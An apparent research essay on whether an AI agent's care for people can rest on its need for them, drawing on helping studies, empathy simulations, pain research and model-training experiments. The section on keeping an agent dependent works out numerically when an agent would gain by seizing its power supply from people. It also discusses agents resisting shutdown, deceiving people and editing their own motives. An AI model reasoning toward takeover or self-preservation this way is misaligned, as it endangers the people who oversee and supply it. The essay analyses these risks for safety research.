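Andreoni and colleagues then tested whether some poor households had not returned the earlier postcards because they thought the grandson was better off than they were. In a new set of postcards, the grandfather wrote that the grandson was waiting for social housing and had trouble paying his bills. Poor households returned 53% of these, not significantly more than before.

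Timing made a clearer difference. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. In a regression that adjusts for time since payday, rich households were still 31 points more likely to return the bank cards, so NYU Abu Dhabi, where Nikiforakis works, overstates the result when it reports that the poor were about as likely as the rich to return the envelopes immediately after payday. Still, the decline suggests that pressing need makes people less likely to help, which is the opposite of what the risk management view predicts.

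Social class is only weakly related to helping. Wu and colleagues reviewed 471 studies and found a correlation of 0.065 between the two, as Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke report in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026). Class therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in helping. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* gives separate correlations of 0.065 for helping in public and 0.016 for helping in private. Some of the apparent generosity of the rich may therefore be concern for their reputation, but the private figure gives no sign that they help less than poorer people.

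Wealth is an imperfect measure of independence, though, because a rich household still relies on farmers, doctors and builders. Much of the help in these studies also went to strangers who were unlikely to return the favour. When Stark and colleagues re-analysed part of Wu's data, they found a correlation of 0.10 where the helper had no direct contact with the person helped, and 0.03 where there was direct contact. They think that poorer people's experience of relying on others makes them more willing to help someone in front of them. That would explain why richer people help barely more than poorer people in direct contact, but the study did not measure reliance.

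A second study by Stark and colleagues did measure it, in 16,368 responses to a German household survey. People who felt less in control of their lives spent slightly more time looking after others. The correlation was only 0.06, and the cause could run the other way, because someone who nurses a sick parent every evening may well feel less in control.

In an experiment closer to the question, Stark and colleagues gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 and paired each with a partner who had received nothing. About half could divide the money however they liked. The rest had to make an offer that their partner could reject, in which case neither would get anything. People who depended on their partner's agreement shared $0.52 on average, and those who did not shared $0.36.

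Some of the extra $0.16 was probably prudence, since a low offer risks rejection. The threshold model describes this kind of gain, which should disappear if the partner loses the power to reject. The other $0.36, more than two-thirds of the larger sum, did not depend on that power. People who received $2 also shared more than people who received $0.50 ($0.68 against $0.20), though this was a slightly smaller share of what they had (34% against 40%).

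Human helping, then, does not seem to depend much on what the helper currently needs from the person helped. This is reassuring about people, but less so about agents whose care comes only from needing others, because the people in these studies had whatever social motives evolution gave them and had all depended on others as children.

### Keeping an agent dependent

If care depends on need, designers could try to preserve the need. One way might be mortal computation, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Ordinary software can survive the loss of any machine it runs on, because anyone can copy it to another. Under Hinton's proposal, a system would learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, so what it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when that hardware failed. Hinton wanted to save energy, not to make machines care, but such a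 system would lack the backups that make present-day software so hard to destroy. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose something similar for simulations, in which the material that runs an agent's decision-making would degrade unless the agent worked to preserve it.

In the threshold model, mortal hardware raises both the chance of a breakdown and the loss that follows, but it doesn't make people any better at rescuing the agent. A mortal robot needs maintenance, but another robot might provide it more cheaply. Its mortality is also incomplete. Hinton noted that such a system could pass on much of its ability by training another to imitate its outputs, so an agent that cared mainly about its projects could hand them to a successor.

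People could instead hold something that the agent can't get elsewhere, such as its electricity, its spare parts or a code that it needs every morning. The agent would then have a strong reason to keep those people alive and willing to help, but also a reason to take the supply from them. Suppose that its future is worth 100 to it with a secure supply. Helping people reduces that by 10, and a 10% chance that they cut it off anyway reduces it by another 10, so cooperating is worth 80. If a failed attempt to seize the supply leads to permanent shutdown, the agent does better to try when its chance of success is above 80%. If it thinks the chance of being cut off is 30%, that threshold falls to 60%.

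A threat that people carry out only when the agent misbehaves does no harm to a cooperative agent. But people make mistakes, run short of money and replace old models with new ones, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to want to control the supply itself. Its owners can weaken that reason by being dependable and asking for little. They have less influence over its chance of successfully taking control, which rises with its abilities. As with Redwood Research's payments, the arrangement works only while such an attempt would probably fail.

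Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. A common predicament might make an agent easier to understand, but having the same priorities doesn't settle who controls a scarce supply, such as the only bottle of water between two people in a desert.

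If an agent needs people's honest opinions, it would find them harder to take by force than a battery, because people can only give them willingly. This looks like the most promising form of dependence, because it rewards the agent for treating people well and not just for keeping them alive. But it lasts only until the agent can match their judgement, and before then the agent might get their opinions more easily by deceiving them about its purpose.

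Dependence also interferes with the work. A robot searching a collapsed building has to keep going when the power is out and nobody can reach it. If it stopped whenever it didn't receive a daily code from headquarters, it would be a worse rescue robot.

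## Care that rests on sharing another's distress

A rescue robot would keep digging without a daily code from headquarters if the distress of the people under the rubble counted as its own. Homeostatic coupling builds this in by adding a partner's drive to the agent's:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

When the weight w is positive, the agent gets a reward for feeding a hungry partner, even if the partner can do nothing for it in return.

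### Observing need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5 and compared four kinds of agent, training each kind 20 times in each of three small simulated worlds. Agents in the "none" condition sense only their own energy, and their reward depends only on keeping it steady. "Cognitive" agents also see the partner's energy, but their reward still doesn't depend on it. "Affective" agents have the coupled drive but can't see the partner's energy, and "full" agents have the coupled drive and can see the partner's energy.

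The simplest environment is the food-sharing game, modeled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. An episode lasts 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent's energy stays Low for ten steps in a row. Possessors in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions rarely fed the Partner, so their episodes were short. With coupling, both agents survived much longer. The "affective" Possessor couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food often, giving the Partner more than it needed. The "full" Possessor learned to pass food when the Partner's energy was Low.

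In the second world, the Partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other. To help, the Possessor has to fetch food, carry it to the Partner without eating it and hand it over. Again, only coupled agents learned to do this. In a version where the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its outward expressions, pairs survived for about 356 steps with cognitive empathy, 2,147 with affective empathy and 2,812 in the best full version. A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats runs out of energy after about 333 steps, so a Possessor that only observed the Partner's state gave it almost no help.

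The third world, which has random accidents, is an open field where both agents can move, collect food and feed each other. Either agent may need the other to rescue it, but agents without coupling still failed to learn to help.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results as the most direct support for their account of care. But all four kinds of agent were equally vulnerable, so the results support coupling much more than vulnerability. Yoshida and Man concluded in the first version of their paper that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis.

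They are also an incomplete test of whether mortality leads to care. The Partner's death ended the episode for the Possessor too, so a Possessor that let the Partner starve also brought about its own end. But the reward formula does not count the end of an episode as a loss, so the Possessor had no incentive to avoid it. If it had the drive to avoid terminal states that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, it might have fed the Partner to save itself. That help would still have been for the Possessor's own sake, and it would have stopped once the Possessor could survive the Partner's death.

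Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison in a much simpler program that does not learn. It simulates how each possible action would affect its own internal state and picks the best one. In a one-step game, a Possessor with an energy of 0.55 can eat a piece of food or pass it to a Partner with an energy of 0.20. The Possessor eats the food if the coupling weight is below about 0.91 and passes it if the weight is higher. Passing the food leaves the Possessor with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the Partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. When Sanyal switched off the coupling, or gave it a false reading of the Partner's energy, the helping stopped.

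As Sanyal points out, the Partner can affect this program's choices only through coupling, so the program could hardly have helped without it. The experiment does not show that observation can never lead to helping in a richer system. For instance, a learning agent might discover that if it feeds its partners, they later feed it.

### When the helper's own energy is secure

Yoshida and Man did not test what a coupled agent does once its own needs are secured. Their formulas are simple enough to derive an answer, and what follows is that derivation.

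In the food-sharing game, the drive is D = −ln P*, where P* is the desirability of an energy level, set at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. D is therefore about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose first that the Possessor has to feed itself. If its energy is High and it passes food instead of eating, it has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, and this risk raises its drive by 0.29 on average. Rescuing a Low Partner lowers the Possessor's drive by 1.47, half the drop in the Partner's drive, so helping is worth the risk. If both agents are Low, however, eating lowers the Possessor's drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47, so it does better to feed itself first.

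Suppose the Possessor's energy stays High whatever it does. Its own part of the drive is then fixed at 0.05, so without coupling it is indifferent between eating the food and passing it. With coupling, a Low Partner raises its total drive to 1.55, and passing the food brings that down to 0.08. Passing still lowers its drive by about 1.47, but no longer reduces its own energy. Coupled care therefore does not depend on the Possessor's present need.

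An agent's own present need can even compete with such care. In the world with five positions, energy varies continuously and a Possessor at −0.3 earns 5 by eating a piece of food. Ignoring the energy it uses on the journey, it earns more by giving the food away only if the Partner's energy is below −0.55. If a cable held the Possessor's own energy at 0, it would lose 1 by eating and would gain by passing the food as soon as the Partner's energy fell below −0.05, so it would respond to mild hunger that it would ignore when hungry itself.

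Sanyal came closest to testing this in an experiment that varied the metabolic load, meaning how much energy the agents used and how much they got from food. The Possessor helped at every coupling weight tested from 0.25 to 1 when the load was low, but at none of them when it was medium or high. This fits the derivation, but the load also affected whether a rescue was feasible in the time available, so the result is only weak evidence that the helper's own security affects whether it helps.

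The derivation depends on adding the two drives together. Suppose a designer instead made the partner's hunger magnify the agent's own, so that

D = D(self) × [1 + w × D(partner)]

An agent with no hunger of its own would then have a drive of zero, no matter how hungry its partner was. It would care only while it was hungry too, so a guaranteed energy supply would end its care. Engineers can avoid this by choosing addition, but that leaves the question of which formula human empathy resembles more.

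Even when the agent adds its partner's drive to its own, coupling has the same gaps as the homeostatic formula. The agent has no reason to help a partner who is at the set point, so a coupled robot would keep a nursing-home resident warm and fed without caring whether she ever saw her friends, unless the formula counted loneliness as a need. It also would not mind if she died painlessly in her sleep, because a dead partner has no drive to add. A designer would have to count the partner's death as a loss, as the vulnerability proposal does with the agent's own. An agent that can edit itself could also relieve its discomfort by lowering w.

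### Learning what distress looks like

An agent that no longer needs anything could still want to relieve a partner's distress but fail to recognise it. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the Possessor received the Partner's energy level directly from the simulation. Real agents have to work it out from behaviour, and in the later experiments the Possessor learned to do this from its own experience of need.

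In these experiments, the same fixed neural network turns each agent's energy level into an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other agent can see. Because the Possessor can sense both its own energy and its own expression, it can train a second network, called a self-decoder, to infer energy levels from expressions. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expressions. If the Possessor has a certain expression when its own energy is −0.6, it takes the same expression on the Partner to mean that the Partner's energy is also −0.6.

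To see whether this training mattered, Yoshida and Man left some decoders at their random starting values. In the best full version, average survival in the world with five positions fell from 2,812 steps to 1,182, a clear difference despite wide variation between runs. With affective empathy it fell from 2,147 to 1,628, which could be chance. Unexpectedly, pairs with an untrained decoder still lasted far longer than pairs without coupling. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous in this world, because it did not happen in the food-sharing game. Perhaps some random decoders produced a signal that rose as the Partner got hungrier, which would have been enough to reward feeding it.

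An agent that had never been in need would have trouble training its decoder. If its energy had always been 0, it would have seen only the expression that goes with 0. A decoder that output 0 for every expression would fit all of its data perfectly, but it would classify a starving Partner as well fed. The agent's coupled drive would then stay at zero, giving it no reason to help. Nobody has tested such an agent, but its decoder could be worse than an untrained one, whose outputs might at least vary with the Partner's condition.

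An agent that went hungry during training and became secure afterwards could avoid this problem by keeping the decoder it had already learned. Designers could also train the decoder on recordings of other agents, labelled with their true energy levels, so that the agent would never have to go hungry itself.

For a robot that looks after people, those recordings would probably be better data than its own experience. Yoshida and Man's method works because the two agents express hunger in the same way. A robot with a low battery does not wince or go pale, so it can learn little from its own states about how to read a human face. It would have to learn that from people whether or not it had needs of its own.

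### People who have never felt pain

A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain and feel little or no pain when injured. If understanding another's pain required having felt pain, they would be bad at recognising it in others.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as the others did, and were about as ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when video clips showed an injury without any visible or audible reaction from the victim, the patients on average judged the injury significantly less painful than the comparison group did, and reacted with less distress. Their judgements also varied more. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher estimates of others' pain, whereas the comparison group showed no such link.

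One would expect this pattern from a decoder trained on other people. Anyone who has learned to read faces can recognize pain in them, but when an injured person shows no sign of pain, the observer has to imagine how the injury would feel. A robot without needs might likewise respond well to a patient who cries out but underestimate the pain of one who has fallen and lies still.

*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues of 13 patients who can't feel pain and 13 people who can. Both groups watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. The patients showed activity in the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which also respond to a person's own pain. Researchers had taken such activity as evidence that we simulate the pain we see. Since the patients had no such pain to simulate, Danziger's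 team suggested that these regions respond to how emotionally unpleasant the scene is.

The two groups may have produced this response in different ways. Greater activity in the two regions went with greater physical arousal in people who feel pain, but not in the patients. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. Danziger's team interpreted this as a sign that they were compensating for not feeling pain themselves.

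These patients still have needs. They know grief and rejection, and may draw on that kind of pain to understand physical pain. Bodily damage still matters to them, and they are more vulnerable to it than most people because they lack the pain that would signal it and can injure themselves without noticing. Their empathy is good evidence that someone can care about a kind of suffering they have never had, but it doesn't show whether an agent that had never suffered in any way could do the same.

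### What painkillers do to empathy

Researchers can also reduce people's pain temporarily and see whether their empathy falls with it. In 2016, Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues gave 80 students either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo. An hour later, the students read short stories about misfortunes such as catching one's fingers in a door or losing one's father. On a scale from 1 to 5, their distress at the physical injuries averaged 2.15 with the drug and 2.75 with the placebo. The drug did not significantly change their general mood.

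In a second experiment, 114 students heard blasts of noise and then imagined another participant hearing them. The drug made the blasts less unpleasant, and this statistically accounted for its effect on empathy.

The drug's effect may not be specific to pain. In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) tested how the same dose affected people's responses to the pleasure of others. According to Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019), it reduced participants' own pleasure and their empathic feelings but did not change how much pleasure they perceived in others.

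A real painkiller might reduce empathy through a chemical side effect unrelated to pain, so Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) used a placebo in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*. They persuaded about half of their 102 participants that an inactive treatment was a powerful painkiller. All the participants then received electric shocks and watched another person receive some. The placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful by 0.79 standard deviations and the other person's by 0.52. They also found watching less unpleasant, even though the researchers had told them that the other person's pain was unchanged.

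In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues gave the placebo treatment to 50 people, half of whom also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's natural opioids. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the other person's pain higher. This suggests that the same natural opioids regulate pain and empathy for pain.

Later results are mixed. In *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) selected people who responded to placebos and found that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula when they saw pictures of others in pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a similar effect with hypnosis. But in *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, a placebo reduced people's own pain but not their ratings of others' pain, and it made watching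 others in pain only slightly less unpleasant.

*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain in a Somatosensory Specific Way* reports a preregistered experiment with 45 people, in which a placebo gel made participants' right hands less sensitive to pain. The gel did not make them less empathic towards pictures of injured right hands than towards pictures of injured left hands. This counts against the idea that people feel another's injury in the matching part of their own body, but it does not rule out a more general link between pain and empathy.

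In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone but told them it was a contrast agent for a brain scan, to try to remove the influence of their expectations. They predicted that the drug would increase both pain and empathy. Instead, participants found their own shocks less painful and were less upset by someone else's, although their estimates of the other person's pain did not change significantly. Pain and shared distress moved in the same direction, though the study was small and the result unexpected.

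Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people's distress at another's pain uses some of the same mechanisms as their own pain. There is weaker evidence that these mechanisms also determine how much they judge the other person to be suffering. Reduced distress may also affect behaviour. Braunstein and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hartmann and colleagues, which reports that placebo analgesia makes people less willing to make a sacrifice to reduce someone else's pain.

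None of this means that people must be in pain to care. When the other person received a shock in these experiments, the participant did not, and participants who had received no painkiller were still distressed by what they saw. If another's pain only magnified one's own, as in the multiplied formula, they should have felt little. Human empathy looks more like

D = g × [D(self) + w × D(partner)]

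where g is a sensitivity that applies to both parts of the sum. A painkiller lowers g, so it dulls a person's own pain and their response to others'. Safety from injury lowers only D(self) and leaves the other part as it was. An artificial agent with the same structure could have all the energy and spare parts it wanted without caring less, but it might care less if it made itself comfortable by turning down its sensitivity to need.

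### When the hardship is over

A secured agent may have been in need for a long time before it solved that problem. Many people would expect this history to make it especially understanding, and there is evidence that past hardship increases people's sympathy. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) describes earlier studies in which people who had suffered from acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to intervene if they saw a child being abused.

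Ruttan and colleagues argue that the effect reverses when the other person fails to cope. They asked people who had signed up for a polar plunge, a jump into icy water, to read about a man called Pat who wanted to take part but gave up because of the cold. Some read the story before their own plunge and others within a week after it. Those who had already jumped judged Pat more harshly.

Ruttan and colleagues tested the explanation in four further studies. In one, they randomly assigned people to different stages of a tiring exam and asked them to evaluate someone who had done badly on it. Those who had finished were harsher than those who had not started or were still taking it. In another, people who had overcome a hardship saw it as easier to overcome. In a third, people who had overcome a hardship judged someone who failed to endure it less favourably than inexperienced people did, but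 judged someone who managed to endure it more favourably. In the last, people wrongly expected those who had been through an ordeal to be the most understanding of someone who could not cope with it.

Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people are this harsh because they know they got through the ordeal themselves and can't bring back how it felt, though they remember that it was bad. Dieters who aren't hungry make a similar mistake when they underestimate how hunger will affect what they eat. An agent that had worked its way out of need could be in a similar position to the people who got through an ordeal, and those who most need its help are often those who have failed to cope.

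The exam result is the best evidence here that present need supports compassion, because people still under strain were kinder than those who had finished. But the strain seems to have worked by reminding them how hard the exam was, and an artificial agent might not need the reminder. It could keep an exact record of its drive during its worst shortage and check that record before judging others. The record would not stop it from reasoning that a person ought to manage because it had managed. To correct that mistake, it would have to understand how its abilities differed from the person's, and that difference would grow as it became more capable.

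## Whether learned care outlasts the need that produced it

A robot that relies on a nurse to charge it every night may come to want the nurse to be well, much as people come to want money. Suppose it then gets its own power supply. If a learned desire lasts only as long as reward follows it, the robot will gradually lose interest in the nurse. But the desire may by then have become a motive in its own right, in which case the robot will keep looking after the nurse even though it gains nothing.

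### How a desire fades

A standard rule in reinforcement learning supports the first prediction. The agent gives an activity, such as helping the nurse, a value V, and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward that followed, and α, the learning rate, is the share of the error that the agent corrects each time. If helping the nurse has reliably led to a reward of 1, V is 1. Once the robot has secured its energy, its drive stays at zero whatever the nurse does, so r is 0. With α at 0.1, V falls to 0.9 after one such experience, 0.81 after two and about 0.12 after 20. Something similar happened to the animals that had learned to warm up before an ethanol injection once the injections stopped.

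V changes only with experience, so a robot that moved to another ward and never met the nurse again would keep V at 1 for years. An agent also stops learning about an activity when it gives the activity up. If helping carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot quits after 12 unrewarded experiences, when V has fallen to 0.28. It would still do the nurse a favour with a penalty of 0.1, but each favour would lower V further, until the robot stopped doing those too. If the robot's own supply fails one night in ten and the nurse steps in, V settles near 0.1, the average reward, instead of falling to zero.

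A more capable agent could lose the desire faster. If it understands that it valued the nurse for the charging, it doesn't need 20 disappointments to work out that the reward has gone. Byrnes gives a human example in the discussion of one of his posts, where he says he didn't drive as a child because it was illegal and dangerous, then started without a second thought when he was old enough. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he holds that the brain promptly unlearns any desire that doesn't capture a lasting pattern in the reward.

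### Motives that outgrow their origins

The psychologist Gordon Allport defended the opposite prediction in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them. His first example is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it, and who still craves it now that he is a wealthy banker.

Another of his examples is closer to the robot and the nurse. A young woman has a child she doesn't want, and looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. With practice she comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him. She sticks by him even though none of her original reasons still applies.

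Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. In another study, an experimenter twice put an irritating coating on rats' ears, four days apart. A month after the start, the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than other rats did. Allport admits that the study doesn't show whether the habit was permanent, and a desire that fades slowly looks just like one that has become independent. For example, if α were 0.001, V would still be 0.98 after 20 unrewarded experiences.

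The human examples have a different weakness, since the original reward may not have been the only one. The sailor may have enjoyed the company and the open air all along. The mother may have had a built-in tendency to become attached to a baby she held every day, in which case fear of the neighbours only kept her close enough for the attachment to form. Allport counted maternal love as acquired, but if it is partly innate, his best case of learned care surviving on its own is instead a case of built-in care that needed time to develop.

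The psychologist William McDougall raised another objection. If habits can become motives, the most practised habits should become the strongest motives, yet people don't spend all day walking or getting dressed because they are good at it. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim. He argued that a skill, such as driving a car, motivates us only while we are still perfecting it, and that lasting interests persist because nobody ever finishes with them. He included love among these interests.

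Looking after a person is never finished either, so on this version of the theory care could last. But the motive would come from a dislike of leaving things incomplete, which somebody would have to build into an artificial agent because the learning rule above contains nothing like it. This motive would also be closer to workmanship than to care. Allport describes a good workman who can't do a slipshod job even when high standards lose him money. A robot like that would keep making a patient's bed perfectly long after it had stopped needing anyone, but it might put the neatness of the bed ahead of the patient's comfort.

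### Can concern for oneself spill over to others?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more specific reason why a selfish agent might come to care. A brain has to judge many situations it has never been in, so it learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's internal representation of it. An animal's representations of its own pain and of another's pain are likely to overlap, since storing every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, would be wasteful. So a reward model that has learned only from the animal's own pain will also predict something bad when another animal is hurt.

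Millidge points out that rats will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat, and that people empathise more with species more closely related to us. Both findings fit his theory, though they would also fit an evolved social drive. He suggests that an AI with a learned reward model might acquire some empathy for people in the same way, especially since so much of its training data comes from them. Its lack of a humanlike body would make this less likely.

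Byrnes objected in a comment on the post, using the example of chocolate. Suppose an agent finds eating chocolate rewarding and therefore predicts a reward when it sees a friend eating some. No reward arrives, and the error corrects the agent's model. After enough such errors, the agent stops predicting a reward when it sees other people eat chocolate.

In a small model of this, the predicted reward is the sum of two weights, one for "chocolate" and one for whoever is eating it, either "me" or "my friend". All three weights start at zero. If the agent learns only from eating chocolate itself, with a reward of 1, "chocolate" and "me" each get a weight of 0.5. The first time it watches its friend eat chocolate, it therefore predicts a reward of 0.5, which is Millidge's empathy. After many experiences of both kinds, the weights settle at 1/3 for "chocolate", 2/3 for "me" and −1/3 for "my friend".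 The agent now predicts 1 for its own chocolate and 0 for its friend's. The two situations still share the "chocolate" weight, so the overlap Millidge describes survives, but it no longer gives the agent any reason to be pleased for its friend.

Byrnes developed the objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. A child who loves tofu might be drawn to a first piece of feta, but would stop confusing the two at the first bite. "Me being happy" and "someone else being happy" differ at least as much, so Byrnes expects any spillover of feeling between them to last minutes at most. He accepts that the two ideas continue to share neurons, and thinks this helps us understand other people.

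But adults do have empathy, so Byrnes thinks evolution built in a mechanism that protects it from correction, partly by pausing this kind of learning in certain situations.

In his replies, Millidge conceded that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, and added that people lose much of their empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may use the spillover as a signal and then supply a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He still hopes that designers could catch the early empathy in an AI and train it into something stronger. By this point both men agree that selfish reward alone won't sustain empathy in an agent that keeps learning.

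Unlike in the chocolate case, the robot was right to expect something good from the nurse's health while the nurse was charging it. That expectation becomes an error only once the robot has its own power supply, and the same correction then applies. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that this point never comes for people, because being nice benefits us in almost every environment we live in. Byrnes answered that his parents' health stopped being in his own interest once he could support himself, so learned self-interest can't explain why grown children still care. The commenter may be partly right about people, who need each other all their lives, but being nice no longer benefits an agent in that way once its needs are secure.

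Some learned reactions do resist correction. A person can be terrified of spiders after thousands of harmless encounters. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains this as a self-fulfilling prediction. The brain predicts fear at the thought of a spider, and the prediction triggers the fear, so no error arises to correct the prediction. Allport also had phobias in mind when he wrote that a single shock can create a lifelong motive. Learned concern for others could conceivably persist in the same way, but only in an agent whose predictions can trigger its rewards, which the simple rule for V doesn't allow.

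### Attachment without feeding

A baby's love for its mother seems to be the clearest case of care that begins in need. In the 1950s most psychologists thought that a baby loves its mother because she relieves its hunger, thirst and pain. Harry Harlow, a psychologist who bred monkeys for research, questioned this because laboratory studies had shown that desires learned through hunger and thirst fade fairly quickly when the food stops coming, whereas people go on loving their mothers for life.

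In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) describes how his laboratory took newborn macaques from their mothers and gave eight of them two artificial mothers each. One was a wooden block covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, the other was bare wire mesh, and both were warm. The cloth mother supplied milk to four of the infants, and the wire mother supplied it to the other four.

The infants spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing, whichever mother fed them. Infants fed by the wire mother became less interested in her as they got older, although their interest should have grown if they learned attachment through feeding. When something frightened the infants, such as a moving toy bear, they ran to the cloth mother even if the wire mother fed them.

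Another four infants grew up without any artificial mother. They were 250 days old and eating solid food when Harlow put a cloth mother and a wire mother in their cages, neither of which gave milk. At first they screamed and kept away, but they became attached to the cloth mother even though it had never fed them. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on it and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. Infants raised with both mothers from birth had spent about twice as long on the cloth mother, so early experience probably matters.

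The attachment also lasted. Harlow removed the mothers from the first four infants when the infants were about five and a half months old, and tested them over the next 185 days, mostly at 30-day intervals. They still rushed to the cloth mother and clung to her, with little or no sign of fading. But the cloth was still soft each time they reached it, so this isn't a clean test of whether an unrewarded desire survives. In some later tests Harlow put the mother under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first, then settled down and explored the room from beside the box, much calmer than when she was absent. So they got something from her presence even when they couldn't touch her, at least over a few short sessions.

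These were small groups of infants, raised in conditions that no monkey would meet in the wild. More importantly for an artificial agent, attachment is different from care. The cloth mother had no well-being to protect, and the monkeys sometimes tore at her covering. The experiment does show that a strong attachment can form through a reward unrelated to food. So a weaned infant's continued attachment to its mother doesn't prove that a desire learned from hunger has become independent of it, because the attachment may never have depended on hunger. This weakens Allport's case and favours the view that lasting attachment has a built-in reward. Contact comfort might itself be called a need, though eating doesn't satisfy it.

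### Stopping the learning

The first prediction assumes the agent keeps learning. If α is zero, V stays at 1 forever, with or without reward. So a model can't lose a desire this way if its developers fix its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before releasing it. Byrnes says brains sometimes work like this too. For example, filial imprinting, in which a young animal learns whom to follow, stops after an early period. But he thinks human desires generally keep updating into adulthood.

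An agent that stopped learning altogether would be of little use in a changing world, so Byrnes separates learning about the world from learning what to want, and considers stopping only the second. A robot could then learn the layout of a new hospital without changing how it feels about nurses.

If designers stopped the robot's desires from updating while it still needed the nurse, they would preserve a V of 1. If they waited until it had had its own supply for five experiences, they would preserve a V of 0.59, and after 20 experiences little would be left. They would also preserve whatever else the robot wanted at that moment, including its mistakes. An agent might even choose to protect its own desires from change.

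Byrnes's main worry about this approach is that a fixed desire can still change in meaning. Suppose a robot wants people to flourish, and its designers make that desire permanent. Its idea of flourishing is a bundle of associations that will shift as it learns more about people, drugs and technologies that nobody has invented yet. A person facing an unfamiliar case can check how it feels, which draws on the social instincts that made the idea appealing. A robot that had learned the desire from being charged would have nothing comparable to draw on. If its desires instead keep updating, they will match the reward more and more closely, including any errors in it. Byrnes offers no solution to either problem.

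### Trained dispositions in language models

Current language models allow a partial test of whether learned care lasts, because developers train them in stages and can check whether later stages undo what earlier ones taught. The models' dispositions didn't come from need, so the test shows only how well something learned survives further learning.

Some dispositions survive further training quite well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training documents were added to show AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. On questions offering a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown, this model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without the added documents. Both models then received the same further training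 on more than two million conversations and a set of preferred answers. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the bad action 9% and 34% of the time, respectively.

Bad dispositions were less durable in this experiment. A third model was trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After the same further training, it chose the bad action less often than the model trained on neither kind of document. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in later training.

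*Value Drifts* (2025) reports similar persistence at a later stage of training. Models acquired their stances on various topics early in supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers. Training them afterward on people's preferences between answers changed those stances very little.

But in neither study was the later training equivalent to the robot's unrewarded visits to the nurse. V falls only when the agent helps and gets no reward. Training that rarely involves a disposition may leave it unchanged because it provides no such experiences, which would make these models more like the robot that moved to another ward.

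Even so, unrelated training can damage learned care. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked models as they learned new tasks after their safety training. Supervised fine-tuning changed their alignment most and fastest, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed it less, but still measurably. This can't happen under the learning rule for V, which keeps a separate number for each activity. A neural network stores everything in the same weights, so learning to write better code can alter how it treats people. Similarly, a robot learning to fold laundry could lose some of its concern for the nurse.

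The same study found that a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour reduced the drift from supervised fine-tuning. In the simple rule, such a penalty would be an extra term that pulls V back towards its starting value V₀:

V ← V + α(r − V) + κ(V₀ − V)

If r is 0, V now settles at κ/(α + κ) of its starting value. When κ equals α, the robot keeps half its concern for the nurse indefinitely, even though helping earns it nothing. The concern no longer depends on the need, as Allport thought could happen, but only because a designer added a term that preserves it.

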